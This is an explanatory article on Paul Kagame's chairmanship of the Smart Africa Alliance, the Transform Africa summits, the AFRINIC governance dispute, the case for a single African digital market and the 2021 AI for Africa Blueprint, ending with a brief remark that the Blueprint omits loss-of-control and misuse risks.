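# Paul Kagame, the Smart Africa Alliance and the Transform Africa summits

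## How the 2013 Kigali summit led to Smart Africa, and what its chair does

Smart Africa is an alliance of 42 African states, with companies and international organisations as partners. It aims to get governments to coordinate their policies on information and communication technology (ICT), including broadband, digital identity and, more recently, artificial intelligence. It grew out of an October 2013 conference in Kigali, the capital of Rwanda, where its permanent staff work. Its highest body is a board of heads of state.

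Paul Kagame, president of Rwanda since 2000, chairs that board. In July 2026 he also became co-chair of the AI for Good Global Commission, with Marc Benioff of the software company Salesforce. According to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026), the commission belongs to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications.

### From Connect Africa to the Manifesto

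In 2007 Rwanda, the ITU, the African Union (AU), the World Bank and several other bodies hosted a forerunner of the 2013 conference in Kigali. Connect Africa brought together more than 1,000 people to discuss broadband. Staff of ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates the internet's names and addresses, later listed its five goals: broadband links between all African capitals and major cities by 2012, connected villages by 2015, rules that favour competition, centres for ICT training, and a national e-strategy in every country. The funding target was $50 billion in five years. By 2013 the African Development Bank put total investment at $75 billion, according to *Connecting the continent accelerating transformation* in The New Times, Rwanda's main English-language daily. That figure does not show how many villages had been connected.

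*Why Smart Africa is smart policy*, a commentary from the American think tank Brookings, credits the idea of a new summit to Kagame and Hamadoun Touré, then head of the ITU. Preparations were well under way by July 2013, when Rwanda held a workshop called Smart Rwanda Days with money from a Korean trust fund at the World Bank. Korea, Japan, SAP, HP and Visa pledged support there for a "Smart Africa agenda", so the name was in use three months before any president endorsed it. According to the World Bank's *Progress on ICTs* (2013), twelve heads of state were expected at the summit in October.

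The summit ran from 28 to 31 October under Kagame's patronage, with Touré as co-host. Seven presidents attended: Kagame, Yoweri Museveni of Uganda, Uhuru Kenyatta of Kenya, Ibrahim Boubacar Keïta of Mali, Blaise Compaoré of Burkina Faso, Ali Bongo Ondimba of Gabon and Salva Kiir of South Sudan. Estimates of total attendance range from 1,200 to more than 2,000.

Kagame's opening remarks on 29 October were short and general. His central line was that "success belongs to those who can innovate" and seize the opportunities open to them, and he called for young Africans to be equipped with the technology (Paul Kagame's website, 2013). According to the fuller notes in oAfrica's *7 African presidents give views on ICT development*, he also said that Rwanda treats ICT as a utility like water and electricity, and that earmarking money for it is not enough unless governments also decide to act. Some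 guests were more specific. Bongo wanted every African country to join the One Laptop per Child programme, and Museveni warned that ICT would cause problems as a standalone sector, cut off from farming and industry.

The summit's product was the Smart Africa Manifesto. African Union's *The 2013 TransformAfrica Summit* describes the order of events: the ICT ministers considered the text at a round table, and the seven heads of state then endorsed it. Who drafted it is less clear. DotConnectAfrica (2013), an organisation that took part, listed its five principles:

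- put ICT at the centre of national development policy
- improve access to ICT, above all to broadband
- use ICT to make government more accountable, efficient and open
- put the private sector first
- use ICT to promote sustainable development

These commitments set a general direction but no amounts or deadlines, so they are much softer than the Connect Africa goals of 2007. The AU announced that the alliance responsible for carrying them out would be a "quadripartite arrangement" of its own Commission, the African Development Bank, the World Bank and the ITU, with governments and companies taking part, but in practice the presidents took the top positions.

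On 30 and 31 January 2014, AU heads of state endorsed the Manifesto at a meeting in Addis Ababa. *Smart Africa*, a page by the International Social Security Association, describes this as extending the Manifesto from seven countries to the whole continent. That is a fair description of its political support, but endorsing the Manifesto did not make a country a member of the alliance, and most took years to join.

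Kagame hosted the first board meeting on 27 June 2014 in Malabo, Equatorial Guinea, on the last day of an AU summit. According to Paul Kagame's website (2014), the board agreed on eight priorities and assigned each to one country: smart cities to Rwanda, data and measurement to Uganda, the ICT industry to Gabon, digital literacy to South Sudan, a scholarship fund to Burkina Faso, the green economy to Senegal, the digital economy to Kenya, and entrepreneurship to Mali. The group had already grown beyond the seven signatories, which did not include Senegal. Kagame pledged the first $200,000 for the scholarships, which were to pay for master's degrees and professional certificates at African training centres.

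### The board, the chair and the secretariat

The board today consists of 42 heads of state, the AU's commissioner for infrastructure and energy, the secretary-general of the ITU, and representatives of companies and development partners, according to allAfrica's *The Smart Africa's Board Unveils the inaugural Africa AI Council* (2025), a press release. The board sets priorities, appoints the head of the secretariat, launches continental strategies and creates new bodies, most recently an advisory council on AI. It seems to have met less often than the twice a year mentioned in an African Union account of a preparatory meeting. Its ninth meeting, held online, took place around the turn of 2021, more than six years after the first.

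Less senior bodies handle most of the work before a matter reaches the presidents. A Steering Committee, which the ITU and the AU Commission co-chair, can approve a project in preliminary form and leave the official launch to the board. CIO Africa's *Smart Africa endorses Africa AI Council* (2025) reports that the committee did this in 2025 with a network of digital health officials. ICT ministers and telecoms regulators also have their own councils.

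The rules on how the board picks its chair and how long the chair serves do not appear to be public. Other posts in the alliance do have terms. The ICT ministers elected Zimbabwe's Tatenda Mavetera to chair their council for two years, according to Africa News Agency's *Digital*, and the first head of the secretariat served for three. Kagame hosted the board in 2014 and was its chair in January 2017, in February 2019, at its ninth meeting and in November 2025. A 2026 article in Zimbabwe's The Herald, *Smart Africa's board unveils inaugural AI council*, still gives him as chair. It is unclear whether the other presidents keep re-electing him or have never voted on the post.

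Reports of the alliance's meetings give some idea of what its chair does. According to ITWeb Africa's *Smart Africa membership more than doubles*, Kagame used the January 2017 meeting to report on the alliance's growth, thank members for supporting the secretariat, and tell them that their commitment now had to produce "wins to our citizens". Estonia's president, Kersti Kaljulaid, attended the February 2019 meeting, where Kagame recommended Estonia's model to the members. As chair, Kagame brings other presidents to meetings, speaks for the group, and gives it a standing that an alliance of ministries would not have.

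The secretariat in Kigali runs the alliance from day to day. Its host-country agreement with Rwanda dates from early 2016. Its first head was Touré, who had recently left the ITU and had initiated the 2013 summit with Kagame. The New Times reported in February 2019 that the board had appointed Lacina Koné, an Ivorian who had managed an IT integration firm, to succeed him. Koné, now director general, explains and defends the alliance's plans in public. Kagame co-initiated the founding summit, hosted it and has led the board ever since. But the ITU co-organised the summit and still co-chairs the Steering Committee, the secretariat prepares the strategies with outside consultants, and other states lead most of the projects.

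Each of those "flagship projects" has a lead country that works on behalf of all the members. The board assigned the first eight. By the ninth board meeting, every member was supposed to lead one. The New Times reported that Rwanda, Kenya, Mali and South Sudan still led roughly the subjects they had received in 2014, while Guinea now led on cross-border connections and Angola on technology parks. It is not clear how the alliance assigns subjects to later members.

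It is also hard to see who pays for what. Companies buy membership at different levels. MyJoyOnline, a Ghanaian news site, reported that Huawei joined as a "Platinum member" and adviser on ICT. An AFRINIC member who has criticised the alliance says a company's seat costs $5,000 to $200,000 and carries no vote. Donors pay for particular programmes. The Mastercard Foundation's *Smart Africa* page describes a four-year scheme that the secretariat carries out, and Germany's development agency, GIZ, has supported the work on internet governance. In March 2026 the alliance counted more than 50 private and development partners, according to CIO Africa's *Smart Africa, Certa Foundation Sign MoU*.

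Smart Africa's membership has grown from 7 states in 2013 to 17 in January 2017, 24 in February 2019, 30 around the turn of 2021 and 42 in November 2025. The first five Transform Africa summits were held in Kigali.

| Transform Africa Summit | Place | Date |
|---|---|---|
| First | Kigali, Rwanda | October 2013 |
| Second | Kigali, Rwanda | October 2015 |
| Third | Kigali, Rwanda | May 2017 |
| Fourth | Kigali, Rwanda | May 2018 |
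| Fifth | Kigali, Rwanda | May 2019 |
| Sixth | Victoria Falls, Zimbabwe | April 2023 |
| Seventh | Conakry, Guinea | November 2025 |

The seventh summit was also originally planned for Kigali, in July 2025. Presidents who sit on the board do not always attend the summits. The New Times named only Kenyatta and Keïta as joining Kagame at the opening of the fifth, when the alliance had about two dozen members.

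### The dispute over internet governance

In 2025, a flagship project on internet governance raised the question of how much the presidents direct. The alliance had launched the project in 2020 with Burkina Faso in the lead. The background is a crisis at AFRINIC, the registry in Mauritius that allocates IP addresses (the numbers that identify devices on the internet) to network operators in Africa and the Indian Ocean. The operators are AFRINIC's members and elect its board. A legal fight with one member, Cloud Innovation, which had leased its addresses to firms in China, left the registry unable to function for about four years. After an annulled vote in June 2025, the members elected a new board in September.

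Smart Africa had meanwhile been preparing a plan for African internet governance as a whole. The consultancy Sense Strategy wrote it in six parts, from a diagnosis to a roadmap, with funding from GIZ and ICANN. The first of its six action areas was the reform of AFRINIC, and the third was a new Council of African Internet Governance Authorities (CAIGA). Koné presented the plan at an ICANN meeting in Dublin on 26 October 2025 as a choice made "under the leadership" of the heads of state. ICANN's transcript, *Smart Africa Internet governance Blueprint Presentation and CAIGA documents final review* (2025), also lists the approvals still needed, first from a working group, then from the Steering Committee and finally from the board.

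Smart Africa's consultant on AFRINIC's legal position separately proposed that the registry get immunity from lawsuits, as international organisations do, through an agreement with Mauritius. If Mauritius refused, the consultant suggested moving AFRINIC to another country or, failing that, having its members dissolve it and start again elsewhere. The consultant, who had sought the views of around 30 people, also proposed a regular internal audit and an end to proxy voting.

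Critics objected mainly to the council. According to CircleID's *Governance or Capture*, Alice Munyua, a Kenyan who once chaired ICANN's committee of governments, argued that the council would centralise control among governments. In Dublin, an official of Nigeria's telecoms regulator asked on whose authority CAIGA would take charge and whether the AU supported it. Dawit Bekele of the Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes an open internet, saw no place in the design for engineers or civil society, but said a body only for coordinating governments would be fine if Smart Africa made that purpose clear.

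The Internet Governance Project's *ICANN fosters some not so smart ideas for AFRINIC* (2025), from a research group at the Georgia Institute of Technology, is the harshest assessment. It argues that political oversight would fix none of the legal weaknesses that had caused AFRINIC's collapse and would leave members with an elected but powerless board. It also challenges the alliance's mandate, arguing that only ICANN and Smart Africa itself chose Smart Africa to carry out the reform, and that the heads of state may be "tokens" the staff have collected rather than the people in charge. This last claim is a guess about motives, but it is hard to rebut because the alliance has no public statutes.

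The same article rejects the more serious accusation that Smart Africa captured the AFRINIC election. All but one of the candidates on the alliance's list won, but an association of internet providers had endorsed a nearly identical list, and the losing candidate, Rodrigue Guiguemde, was the one closest to Smart Africa. Amin Dayekh, a network engineer and AFRINIC member, says the alliance circulated its preferred names in a closed meeting in April 2025. If so, it campaigned early and privately, but the overlap between the lists still would not prove that it decided the result.

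Guiguemde, who moderated the Dublin session for the secretariat, also gave the alliance's main reply. Guiguemde said CAIGA was an organ of Smart Africa like its other councils and was "not coming to replace anything". According to the session's ICANN transcript, Guiguemde listed a year of consultations, from Istanbul in November 2024 to Accra in September 2025, and promised more. The word "Authorities" in CAIGA's name had already been changed to "agencies". Erik Almqvist of Sense Strategy added that the council would coordinate and would not set standards. Others in the room also defended the idea. One speaker blamed the AFRINIC crisis partly on too little government involvement, and a Kenyan regulator thought Smart Africa was a sensible host because presidents sit on its board.

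The draft rules fit the milder reading better than the critics allow, though not completely. *ICANN denied "Joint Work" with SMART AFRICA* (Dayekh, 2025) quotes passages that let the council offer "recommendations and guidance" to the boards of African internet institutions and follow up on what they do, which is less than the power to give them orders. Dayekh complained there that AFRINIC's members had no part in approving the reforms, but Dayekh's later CircleID article, *When Neutrality Isn't Neutral*, quotes a final report that sends the new bylaws to a members' meeting first and then to the heads of state. Either the text changed or the passages concern different documents. Still, a small registry would find it awkward to ignore advice from a council backed by 42 presidents, and the alliance's own slides listed "infrastructure sovereignty" among CAIGA's purposes.

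Smart Africa had presented the plan as the result of two years of joint work with ICANN, but ICANN distanced itself from it. In *Request for Clarification on ICANN's Engagement with Smart Africa* (Lindqvist, 2025), ICANN's chief executive, Kurt Erik Lindqvist, told critics that ICANN had committed $40,000 to the wider plan but had neither asked for proposals on AFRINIC nor endorsed CAIGA. Under ICANN's criteria, a regional registry must be independent, open to members and supported by its community, and Lindqvist wrote that it was "not clear" that CAIGA met this test. In May 2026, he added in *Request for Clarification Regarding Reported April 2025 Smart Africa Meeting on AFRINIC* (Lindqvist, 2026) that Smart Africa had invited ICANN to observe its April 2025 meeting on the registry, and that ICANN had declined in order to stay neutral.

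The secretariat intended to put the AFRINIC reforms to the heads of state in Conakry in November 2025, with Kagame chairing. The board does not seem to have published any decision on the reforms or on CAIGA.

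## Kagame's case for a single African digital market

In a single digital market, people and companies can buy digital services, pay for them and move data across borders under compatible rules. Smart Africa wants the whole continent to have one by 2030, a target date it shares with the African Union. In GIZ's interview *The old Africa does not exist anymore*, Koné says that a digital identity from one country would work in another, national systems would exchange data securely, and regional markets would function as a whole.

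Such a market has six main parts, and each needs a different change from governments:

- Connections: governments have to let several companies carry traffic across the border. International mobile prices in Tanzania fell by 68% after the country ended the monopoly on its gateway, the exchange through which calls enter and leave, according to Horvitz and Forge (2016), in *East Africa One Network Area roaming initiative*, a case study for the ITU.
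- Roaming: regulators have to cap what networks charge each other, and finance ministries have to drop their taxes on calls from neighbouring countries. They must act together, because no regulator can set prices on a foreign network.
- Payments: central banks have to let their payment systems settle with each other directly. *Dismantling Borders* (2026), an article on Africa.com, puts the loss on payments that travel through London or New York at 7–8%, or $70 to $80 on a transfer of $1,000.
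- Digital identity: each government has to accept electronic IDs from the others, which means trusting how they register people.
- Data transfers: governments have to let data leave the country under agreed safeguards, and relax any laws that require companies to store it at home.
- Regulation: laws on licences, taxes and consumer protection can differ, but a company that complies in one country should not have to start again in the next.

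### Kagame's argument from 2015 to 2019

Kagame built the case over several short speeches, mostly at Transform Africa summits. His keynote at the second summit (Kagame, 2015) was largely about technology within a country. One example was Kigali's street addresses, which many residents ignored until Google Maps included them and delivery firms began to use them. The only cross-border example was that East African states had made it cheaper to call each other. Kagame said that traffic had risen by 400%, prices had fallen and revenues had grown, with "no extra investment besides political will".

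The president's website, paulkagame.rw (2015), reports a better-known remark from the same day, that investing in ICT is "not at the expense of other sectors" because every sector benefits. The remark is not in the published keynote, and Kagame may have made it off script or in a panel discussion. It is too strong as a statement about budgets, since a government cannot spend the same money on both fibre cables and clinics, but it makes more sense as a claim about returns. Kagame also softened it by asking for sufficient investment "at least in terms of focus and attention".

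The 2017 summit speech dealt with smart cities and the risk that technology would widen the gap between rich and poor (paulkagame.rw, 2017), and added little about markets. That year, Kagame and Strive Masiyiwa, founder of the telecoms company Econet, proposed an economic forum to precede each summit. The forum first met on 7 May 2018 (tralac, *President Kagame co-chairs Broadband Commission Meeting, addresses Transform Africa Economic Forum*, 2018), and Kagame used it to make his fullest case for a single digital market.

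Press reports of that speech say Kagame called the digital market "a facilitator of economic integration". African Voice's *AU chair advocates single digital market* (2018) gives the phrase as a paraphrase and TechMoran's *Kagame advocates for single African digital market* gives it as a direct quotation, but it is not in the published text. In that text, Kagame proposed that technological integration should be "the vanguard of economic integration more generally". This is a bolder claim, because it has technological integration leading other kinds of integration rather than only helping them.

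Kagame wanted to put technology first because regional cooperation on it had already produced results, while other integration projects had "languished" for decades. He also argued that technology brings common standards, and that many governments had handed the sector to professional regulators, which helped keep politics from slowing progress. His main complaint was that phone calls between African countries often left the continent and came back, like passengers who have to change planes in Europe, and that callers paid for the detour as if for "a visa".

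The next day Kagame opened the summit itself, whose theme was "Accelerating Africa's Single Digital Market" (Lajčák 2018, *Transform Africa Summit 2018*). Kagame was more cautious this time, saying that even the most advanced technology could not make up for weaknesses elsewhere in an economy, and that the new African Continental Free Trade Area (AfCFTA) would change the continent only if governments carried it out. Kagame also called it a "myth" that Africa must look abroad to fund large projects, pointing to the billions the continent loses each year through unpaid taxes and private wealth sent overseas.

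At a summit in May 2019, Kagame (2019) argued that only integration and cooperation could enlarge Africa's market and protect its people's interests, above all through common laws and sensible management of ICT infrastructure. He warned of "tendencies to want to marginalise or divide our continent" and said that a common African agenda should not worry anyone. The New Times reported that, on a panel at the same summit, he also said that governments should improve the investment climate and bring down costs, and that neither they nor private companies should work alone. The African Union's *African Leaders call for a common Digitalization Agenda* (2019) attributes the call for joint investment to all three presidents present.

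### How well the premises hold up

The argument depends on three assumptions: national markets are too small, differing rules raise costs, and African states get better terms when they take a common position.

Rwanda is a small market, with about 12 million people in 2017. The 17 states then in Smart Africa had about 360 million, or 30 times as many. A developer in Kigali who could sell to all of them on equal terms would have a much better chance of recovering the cost of an app. As more states joined, the total rose to more than 500 million for 22 members, according to The New Times, and Koné now gives a figure of more than 1.1 billion. The argument about small markets is much weaker for Nigeria, which has over 200 million people.

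Population also overstates the number of customers. *Africa's digital edge*, a brief from the European Union's security studies institute, reports that only 36% of Africans were online in 2025 (Bômont and Marangio, 2026). At that rate, the 360 million people would include about 130 million internet users, and Rwanda's 12 million about 4 million. It is also unclear how much they would buy from each other. Trade within Africa makes up about 18% of African exports, compared with 69% in Europe, according to slides by Smart Africa (2025). The alliance treats the difference as untapped potential, but some of it may exist because African economies produce similar goods and sell their raw materials overseas, which digital rules would not change.

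There is good evidence that national rules raise costs, though they are not the only cause. When East African regulators collected roaming prices in 2014, they found that government surcharges made up 86% of one wholesale tariff. They also found that the most expensive call from Tanzania to a neighbouring country was priced at about 60 times the cheapest, a difference that costs could not explain. One operator earned about $2.70 in roaming revenue for every dollar it spent on the service. Horvitz and Forge blame weak competition as well as taxes, so harmonised laws would not be enough to bring prices down unless they also capped prices or let in competitors.

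Companies can do some of this without common laws. About a decade before the case study, the operator Celtel, later renamed Zain, let customers roam across its East African networks at domestic prices, after Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda had given it gateway licences. Some rivals formed a partnership to offer a similar deal. It later eroded, reportedly because some governments imposed new taxes and surcharges. This supports Kagame's view that companies also need governments to cooperate.

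The claim about bargaining power has the least evidence. Africa does depend on outside suppliers, with Android, Windows and iOS holding 94% of its operating system market in 2024. Bômont and Marangio argue that compatible rules on data and security would strengthen African countries' position with such firms. That is plausible, because a supplier can ignore one small country more easily than forty. But Ghana, Zambia and Zimbabwe each turned down health deals with the United States over concerns about data, so a single state can at least refuse. Getting a supplier to improve its offer is harder, and Kagame gives no example in his speeches of African states achieving that together.

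### What happened when East Africa cut roaming charges

The East African network that Kagame praised in 2015 is the best test of the argument so far. It was officially named the One Network Area, though Kagame called it the One Area Network. Smart Africa later adopted the idea for the whole continent as the One Africa Network. In 2018 Kagame cited the alliance's work on the One Africa Network as a success of regional integration, but Smart Africa did not run the East African scheme.

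The decision came from a May 2014 summit of the Northern Corridor Integration Projects, through which Kenya, Rwanda, Uganda and South Sudan plan joint infrastructure. Ministers and regulators of the East African Community (EAC), the regional bloc, then worked out the details, which national regulators put into practice. They based the price caps on prices some companies already accepted. The lowest wholesale price in each country averaged 7.63 US cents a minute including surcharges, so they set the wholesale cap at 7 cents before surcharges. The lowest retail price for a call inside the visited country averaged 8.7 cents, and they set the retail cap at 10. They also abolished charges for receiving calls and exempted regional calls from surcharges.

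Kenya and Rwanda started the One Network Area in October 2014. In December Kenyatta, Museveni and Kagame told their ministers to have the whole scheme working by January, according to The EastAfrican's *EA to adopt One Network Area, call rates to drop* (2014). Uganda and South Sudan joined that month.

| Measure, from Horvitz and Forge | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Safaricom customer in Uganda calling home to Kenya, per minute | 85 Kenyan shillings (November 2013) | 10 shillings (December 2015) |
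| Same customer receiving a call, per minute | 25 shillings | Free |
| Rwanda's roaming traffic, per quarter | 5.8 million minutes (to September 2014) | 27.2 million minutes (to September 2015) |
| Calls from Rwanda to Uganda, per month | 1.15 million minutes (before January 2015) | 7 million minutes (May 2015) |
| Kenya's roaming calls, per month | About 4 million (before February 2015) | About 12 million |

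In 2013, a Kenyan trader in Kampala who called home for ten minutes and then received a ten-minute call would have paid 1,100 shillings, 850 for the first call and 250 for the second. Two years later, the same calls would have cost 100 shillings (about one US dollar), or 91% less.

Not everyone saved that much. New Vision's *Calls between Uganda and Rwanda up by 800%* (2015) reported that average prices fell from 28 to 10 cents a minute, a 64% cut, while slides on the ITU's website give 83%. MTN Rwanda's older regional plan charged 291 francs a minute for a call home before and after the change. Roaming also remained a small business, amounting to less than 0.4% of domestic call minutes in both Kenya and Rwanda even in the third quarter of 2015.

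Kagame's figure of 400% is close to the 372% rise in Rwanda's roaming minutes. ITWeb Africa's *Kagame lauds One Area Network initiative* (2015) reports that he also said at the same summit that revenues had risen 25%, prices had fallen 50%, and subscriptions had risen "around 300 times", which must be a slip.

Kagame's claim in the keynote that "everyone was a winner" is harder to accept. The scheme made regional calls much cheaper than calls from the rest of the world, so fraudsters began to disguise international calls as regional ones. A call from Europe would reach Kenya over the internet, pass through a box of local SIM cards, and arrive in Uganda looking like a Kenyan call, which avoided Uganda's tax on international traffic. One large Ugandan operator estimated that this had cost the country $4.8 million in 2015. By its figures, total income from incoming calls, including excise duty,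 fell from $7.6 million in the first quarter to an estimated $4.9 million in the fourth, and the duty alone fell by two thirds.

Those figures come from an interested party, but they fit the wider traffic data. Between January 2014 and July 2015, Uganda's incoming calls from outside the region fell from about 26 million to 16 million minutes a month, while regional calls rose from 6 million to 30 million. Some of the growth Kagame celebrated was therefore probably fake. Horvitz and Forge blame the price gap rather than the scheme, though the scheme widened that gap. They still judge the scheme worthwhile, since callers clearly gained and roaming fell only from 1.34% to 1.10% of revenue at the one operator that shared its accounts.

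The claim that the network needed only political will is partly right. Four countries got the scheme running within about eight months of the presidents' decision, which is very fast for a regional agreement. But operators also had to install switches and reprogram their billing, and governments had to buy systems to detect fraud.

The presidents also had legal power, because the EAC treaty places the decisions of the bloc's organs, including summits of its heads of state, above national law on matters the treaty covers. Smart Africa's board has no known equivalent power. Horvitz and Forge list such a legal basis among the conditions for extending the network, along with competing gateways, early talks with operators and enough cross-border travel to justify the effort. Even in East Africa, progress was uneven. The presidents added text messages in September 2015, but regulators and companies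 could not agree on how to price mobile data, and in early 2016 Burundi and Tanzania were still considering whether to join.

### Progress towards the 2030 target

The AfCFTA, which 44 countries signed in Kigali in March 2018, is the most likely source of binding digital rules for the whole continent. Its main agreement has been in force since 2019, and Somalia became the 50th state to ratify it in September 2026, according to allAfrica's *Somalia Formally Joins AfCFTA to Drive Continental Trade Growth* (2026). But the digital rules are in a separate Protocol on Digital Trade. AU leaders adopted it in February 2024 and added eight annexes a year later, including ones on digital identity, cross-border payments and data transfers, according to Chitongo's *AfCFTA Digital Trade Protocol* (2026). The protocol takes effect 30 days after the 22nd country ratifies it.

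The AfCFTA's digital trade protocol still looks some way from entering into force. By December 2024 only nine countries had signed it, and Rwanda was not among those listed in Sabiiti's *African Leaders Discuss Way forward On Single Digital Trade Market* (2024). In September 2026 the AfCFTA was counting on Ghana and Kenya to help secure the first ratifications of its key second-phase protocols, according to Africa Intelligence's *AfCFTA steps up efforts to secure support for its second phase* (2026). The main agreement took little more than a year to go from signature to entry into force, whereas almost three years have already passed since the digital protocol was adopted.

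Smart Africa cannot pass laws to fill this gap, so it builds systems that countries can choose to join. Its work on digital identity has progressed furthest. Six countries signed a declaration on compatible digital IDs around 2023, according to Biometric Update's *Major AI, DPI initiatives to support Africa single digital market unveiled*. A pilot now links Rwanda, Ghana and Benin, and Koné says 18 more countries are joining. The alliance presented a data exchange platform at its November 2025 summit in Conakry, as Graphic Online's *Africa accelerates plans for a single digital market by 2030* reported. The board also approved a plan for a single market in digital health that month, but the next step is to set up governance for the network that will carry it out, according to allAfrica's *Smart Africa Board Approves the Digital Health Blueprint*.

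The main effort on payments comes from outside the alliance. An executive of Afreximbank, a trade bank owned largely by African states and institutions, told a Kigali forum in 2024 that its Africa Trade Gateway can ease payments between countries without a change of currency. The AfCFTA launched a Digital Trade Corridor in 2026, which Business & Financial Times' *AfCFTA digital trade corridor* (2026) calls a significant step. Kenya's president, William Ruto, still described a "unified and borderless digital market" as yet to be established when he hosted African ICT ministers in April 2026, according to Dawan Africa (2026).

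### The problem of national rules

An obvious objection to a single digital market is that governments want to keep their own rules on data, tax and licensing. Smart Africa's slides list "50+ countries with digital laws and regulations" as an obstacle. Some of these rules bring in a lot of money. Global Voice Group, a contractor that helps African governments collect telecoms surcharges, claimed to have delivered $1 billion to its clients in about five years. In 2019, Pierre Guislain of the African Development Bank warned that vested interests might resist more openness, according to Africa Briefing's *Africa's Digital Economy poised to explode as regional integration opens new markets*.

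Data is the most awkward case because the alliance wants both national control and free movement. Koné argues in the GIZ interview that a country without meaningful control over its data does not really own its development. A government could use the same argument to keep all its data at home. Bômont and Marangio see local storage as crucial to African sovereignty but warn that overly strict rules could split the continent's markets. The two aims are compatible if countries build data centres at home and still allow transfers under common safeguards, but they would have to trust each other's enforcement.

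Koné's first answer is that no African country can achieve digital sovereignty alone, because its market is too small and the infrastructure costs too much. His second is that regions such as the EAC and its West African counterpart, ECOWAS, will integrate first, and the alliance will then bring them together. Smart Africa has signed a cooperation agreement with the East African regulators' organisation to this end, according to Telecompaper's *East African Communications Organisation and Smart Africa work towards Single Digital Market*. Koné calls the 2030 target "entirely realistic". Kagame (2016) had defended a similar approach to trade, saying that countries that were ready should go ahead while "leaving the door open for others".

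Starting with regions makes sense because the roaming scheme succeeded that way. But the identity pilot provides little evidence of whether governments will give up tax revenue or control over licences, because recognising a neighbour's ID requires neither. At the 2024 forum in Kigali, the AfCFTA's secretary-general, Wamkele Mene, recommended East Africa as an example to the rest of the continent, but the EAC's deputy secretary-general, Annette Ssemuwemba, said that the bloc's customs and cargo-tracking systems still needed redesigning to work as one. A few regional groups with shared IDs and cheaper calls seem achievable by 2030, but a continental market seems unlikely, particularly while too few countries have ratified the protocol that would give it legal force.

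## The 2021 Artificial Intelligence for Africa Blueprint

The Blueprint is a guide for African governments that want to write a national AI strategy. An online library's record, *Artificial Intelligence for Africa* (Mashishi and Marwala, 2021), dates it to 10 November 2021 and lists two of its editors as authors. Few countries had an AI strategy at the time. The Blueprint lists Mauritius among the first to adopt one and mentions six other countries that were still working on theirs.

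### Who wrote it

South Africa led the *Artificial Intelligence for Africa Blueprint* (Sedola, Pescino and Greene, 2021) as its flagship project for the alliance. Germany's development ministry supported the work through GIZ, and three consultants at GFA Consulting wrote the text. The eight editors were a South African official, three academics from the University of Johannesburg, two GIZ staff and two members of the secretariat. The contributors included Rwanda, Uganda, the African Union, the ITU, the World Bank, Intel and Microsoft.

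The Blueprint has forewords by Cyril Ramaphosa, South Africa's president, and Lacina Koné. Ramaphosa, who had chaired the African Union in 2020, wrote that Africa was "not fully prepared" for the opportunities of AI. Koné presented the Blueprint as a step towards the single digital market and hoped it would lead to ethical AI policies, products made in Africa, open data and more investment.

The Blueprint does not mention Kagame or the alliance's board. He is connected to it because he chaired the board of the alliance, which published it, and because his government contributed. Quoting the Blueprint as Kagame's own view of AI would be a mistake.

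### What it recommends

The blueprint's central aim is AI made "for Africa by Africa". Sedola and colleagues argue that most national strategies aim for world leadership in AI, which African countries cannot realistically match. They recommend that these countries look for a profitable niche, build systems for local problems with local data, and depend less on foreign platforms.

The blueprint's best example of a niche is speech recognition. Africans speak an estimated 2,000 native languages, and a farmer who cannot read could get advice by talking to a computer in her own. The Rwandan start-up Digital Umuganda was already collecting recordings of Kinyarwanda and publishing them for anyone to use. It is less clear whether such a niche would be profitable, or who would pay for it. The blueprint notes that American start-ups attract more venture capital in one morning ($155 million) than those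 in Southern Africa did in all of 2017 ($77 million).

A national strategy should have five pillars:

- Human capital: schools should teach basic coding, mathematics and logical thinking from the primary years.
- From lab to market: governments should set up business incubators that work closely with leading universities.
- Networking: countries should send more delegates to the international committees that write technical standards for AI.
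- Infrastructure: governments should publish their own data in a form that developers can use to train AI systems.
- Regulation: regulators should let companies test new products under supervision before writing detailed rules.

The Blueprint also has a roadmap for the whole continent. Governments would compare their AI policies and learn from each other through a regional working group, which Smart Africa had already set up. They would then hold conferences and workshops to agree on which public data to share and in what format.

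The blueprint's most ambitious proposal is a "federated" cloud platform. Each country would keep its own data centres, but common rules would let users elsewhere in Africa store data and run programs on them. A university without a powerful computer could then train a model on one in another country. The first step would be an inventory of the computers that African countries already have.

### The rule for regulation

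The Blueprint treats law as a last resort. A government should pass hard law, meaning rules it can enforce, only if there is a particular concern about AI that neither the market nor soft law can resolve. Sedola and colleagues name three areas where hard law is probably the only option:

- copyright and patents, because AI systems are mostly software
- rules that encourage investment and the sharing of technology, protect intellectual property, and make people accountable for AI systems
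- unfair competition and similar laws, which already apply to AI but may need better enforcement

For everything else, the Blueprint favours three softer methods. The first is the regulatory sandbox, in which a company tries out a product on real customers while a regulator watches. The second is technical standards, such as those of the engineers' association IEEE, which had more than 30 on AI in force or in preparation. The third is public procurement, where a government sets ethical conditions for the AI it buys. Procurement has more force than a voluntary code because a supplier that ignores the conditions loses the contract.

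The Blueprint gives two reasons for this caution: parliaments would struggle to draft good laws on such a new subject, and too much regulation could stifle innovation. It also acknowledges that too little would leave consumers unprotected.

Suppose a bank's AI system turns down women for loans more often than men who are equally likely to repay. A regulator following the Blueprint would first check whether competition from fairer banks was solving the problem, then try a code of conduct or a technical standard, and propose a new law only if those failed. But the Blueprint does not explain how long the regulator should wait or who decides that the code or standard has failed. In the meantime, the women would have to rely on whatever anti-discrimination law their country already had.

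The choice of three areas for hard law is also odd. The second is so broad that it could justify a general AI law. Data protection is missing, even though the Blueprint, in its final chapter, urges countries without a data protection law to make one a priority and recommends a common regulation for the continent. The list makes more sense if it covers only AI systems and leaves data to other laws.

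### Risks it covers and leaves out

The Blueprint discusses five main risks:

- Exclusion: the United States, China and Europe lead the development of AI, so they could take most of the profits and dominate the debate about rules.
- Bias: most health data used to train AI comes from a few regions, so the resulting systems may work badly for African patients.
- Privacy: AI needs large amounts of data, and even projects for the public good can undermine people's control over theirs.
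- Job loss: automation may replace workers, a concern that the authors report from South Africa.
- Bad regulation: governments may write too many rules or too few.

On ethics, Sedola and colleagues borrow from a United Nations panel on digital cooperation, which recommended that AI systems be explainable, that humans be accountable for them, and that "life and death decisions should not be delegated to machines". The Blueprint does not develop this last point, which could apply to weapons, to a hospital system that decides which patients to treat first, or to both.

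The Blueprint does not mention loss of control, in which an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot stop it. Nor does it mention the misuse of very capable AI, for example to design weapons. Its closest references are a mention of cybercrime and a warning that badly informed regulation could lead to "political abuse".

That year, however, the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights adopted a resolution asking states to keep AI under human control and to make this a human rights principle, according to the African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024). The resolution dealt with human control as a matter of rights, not as a technical problem.

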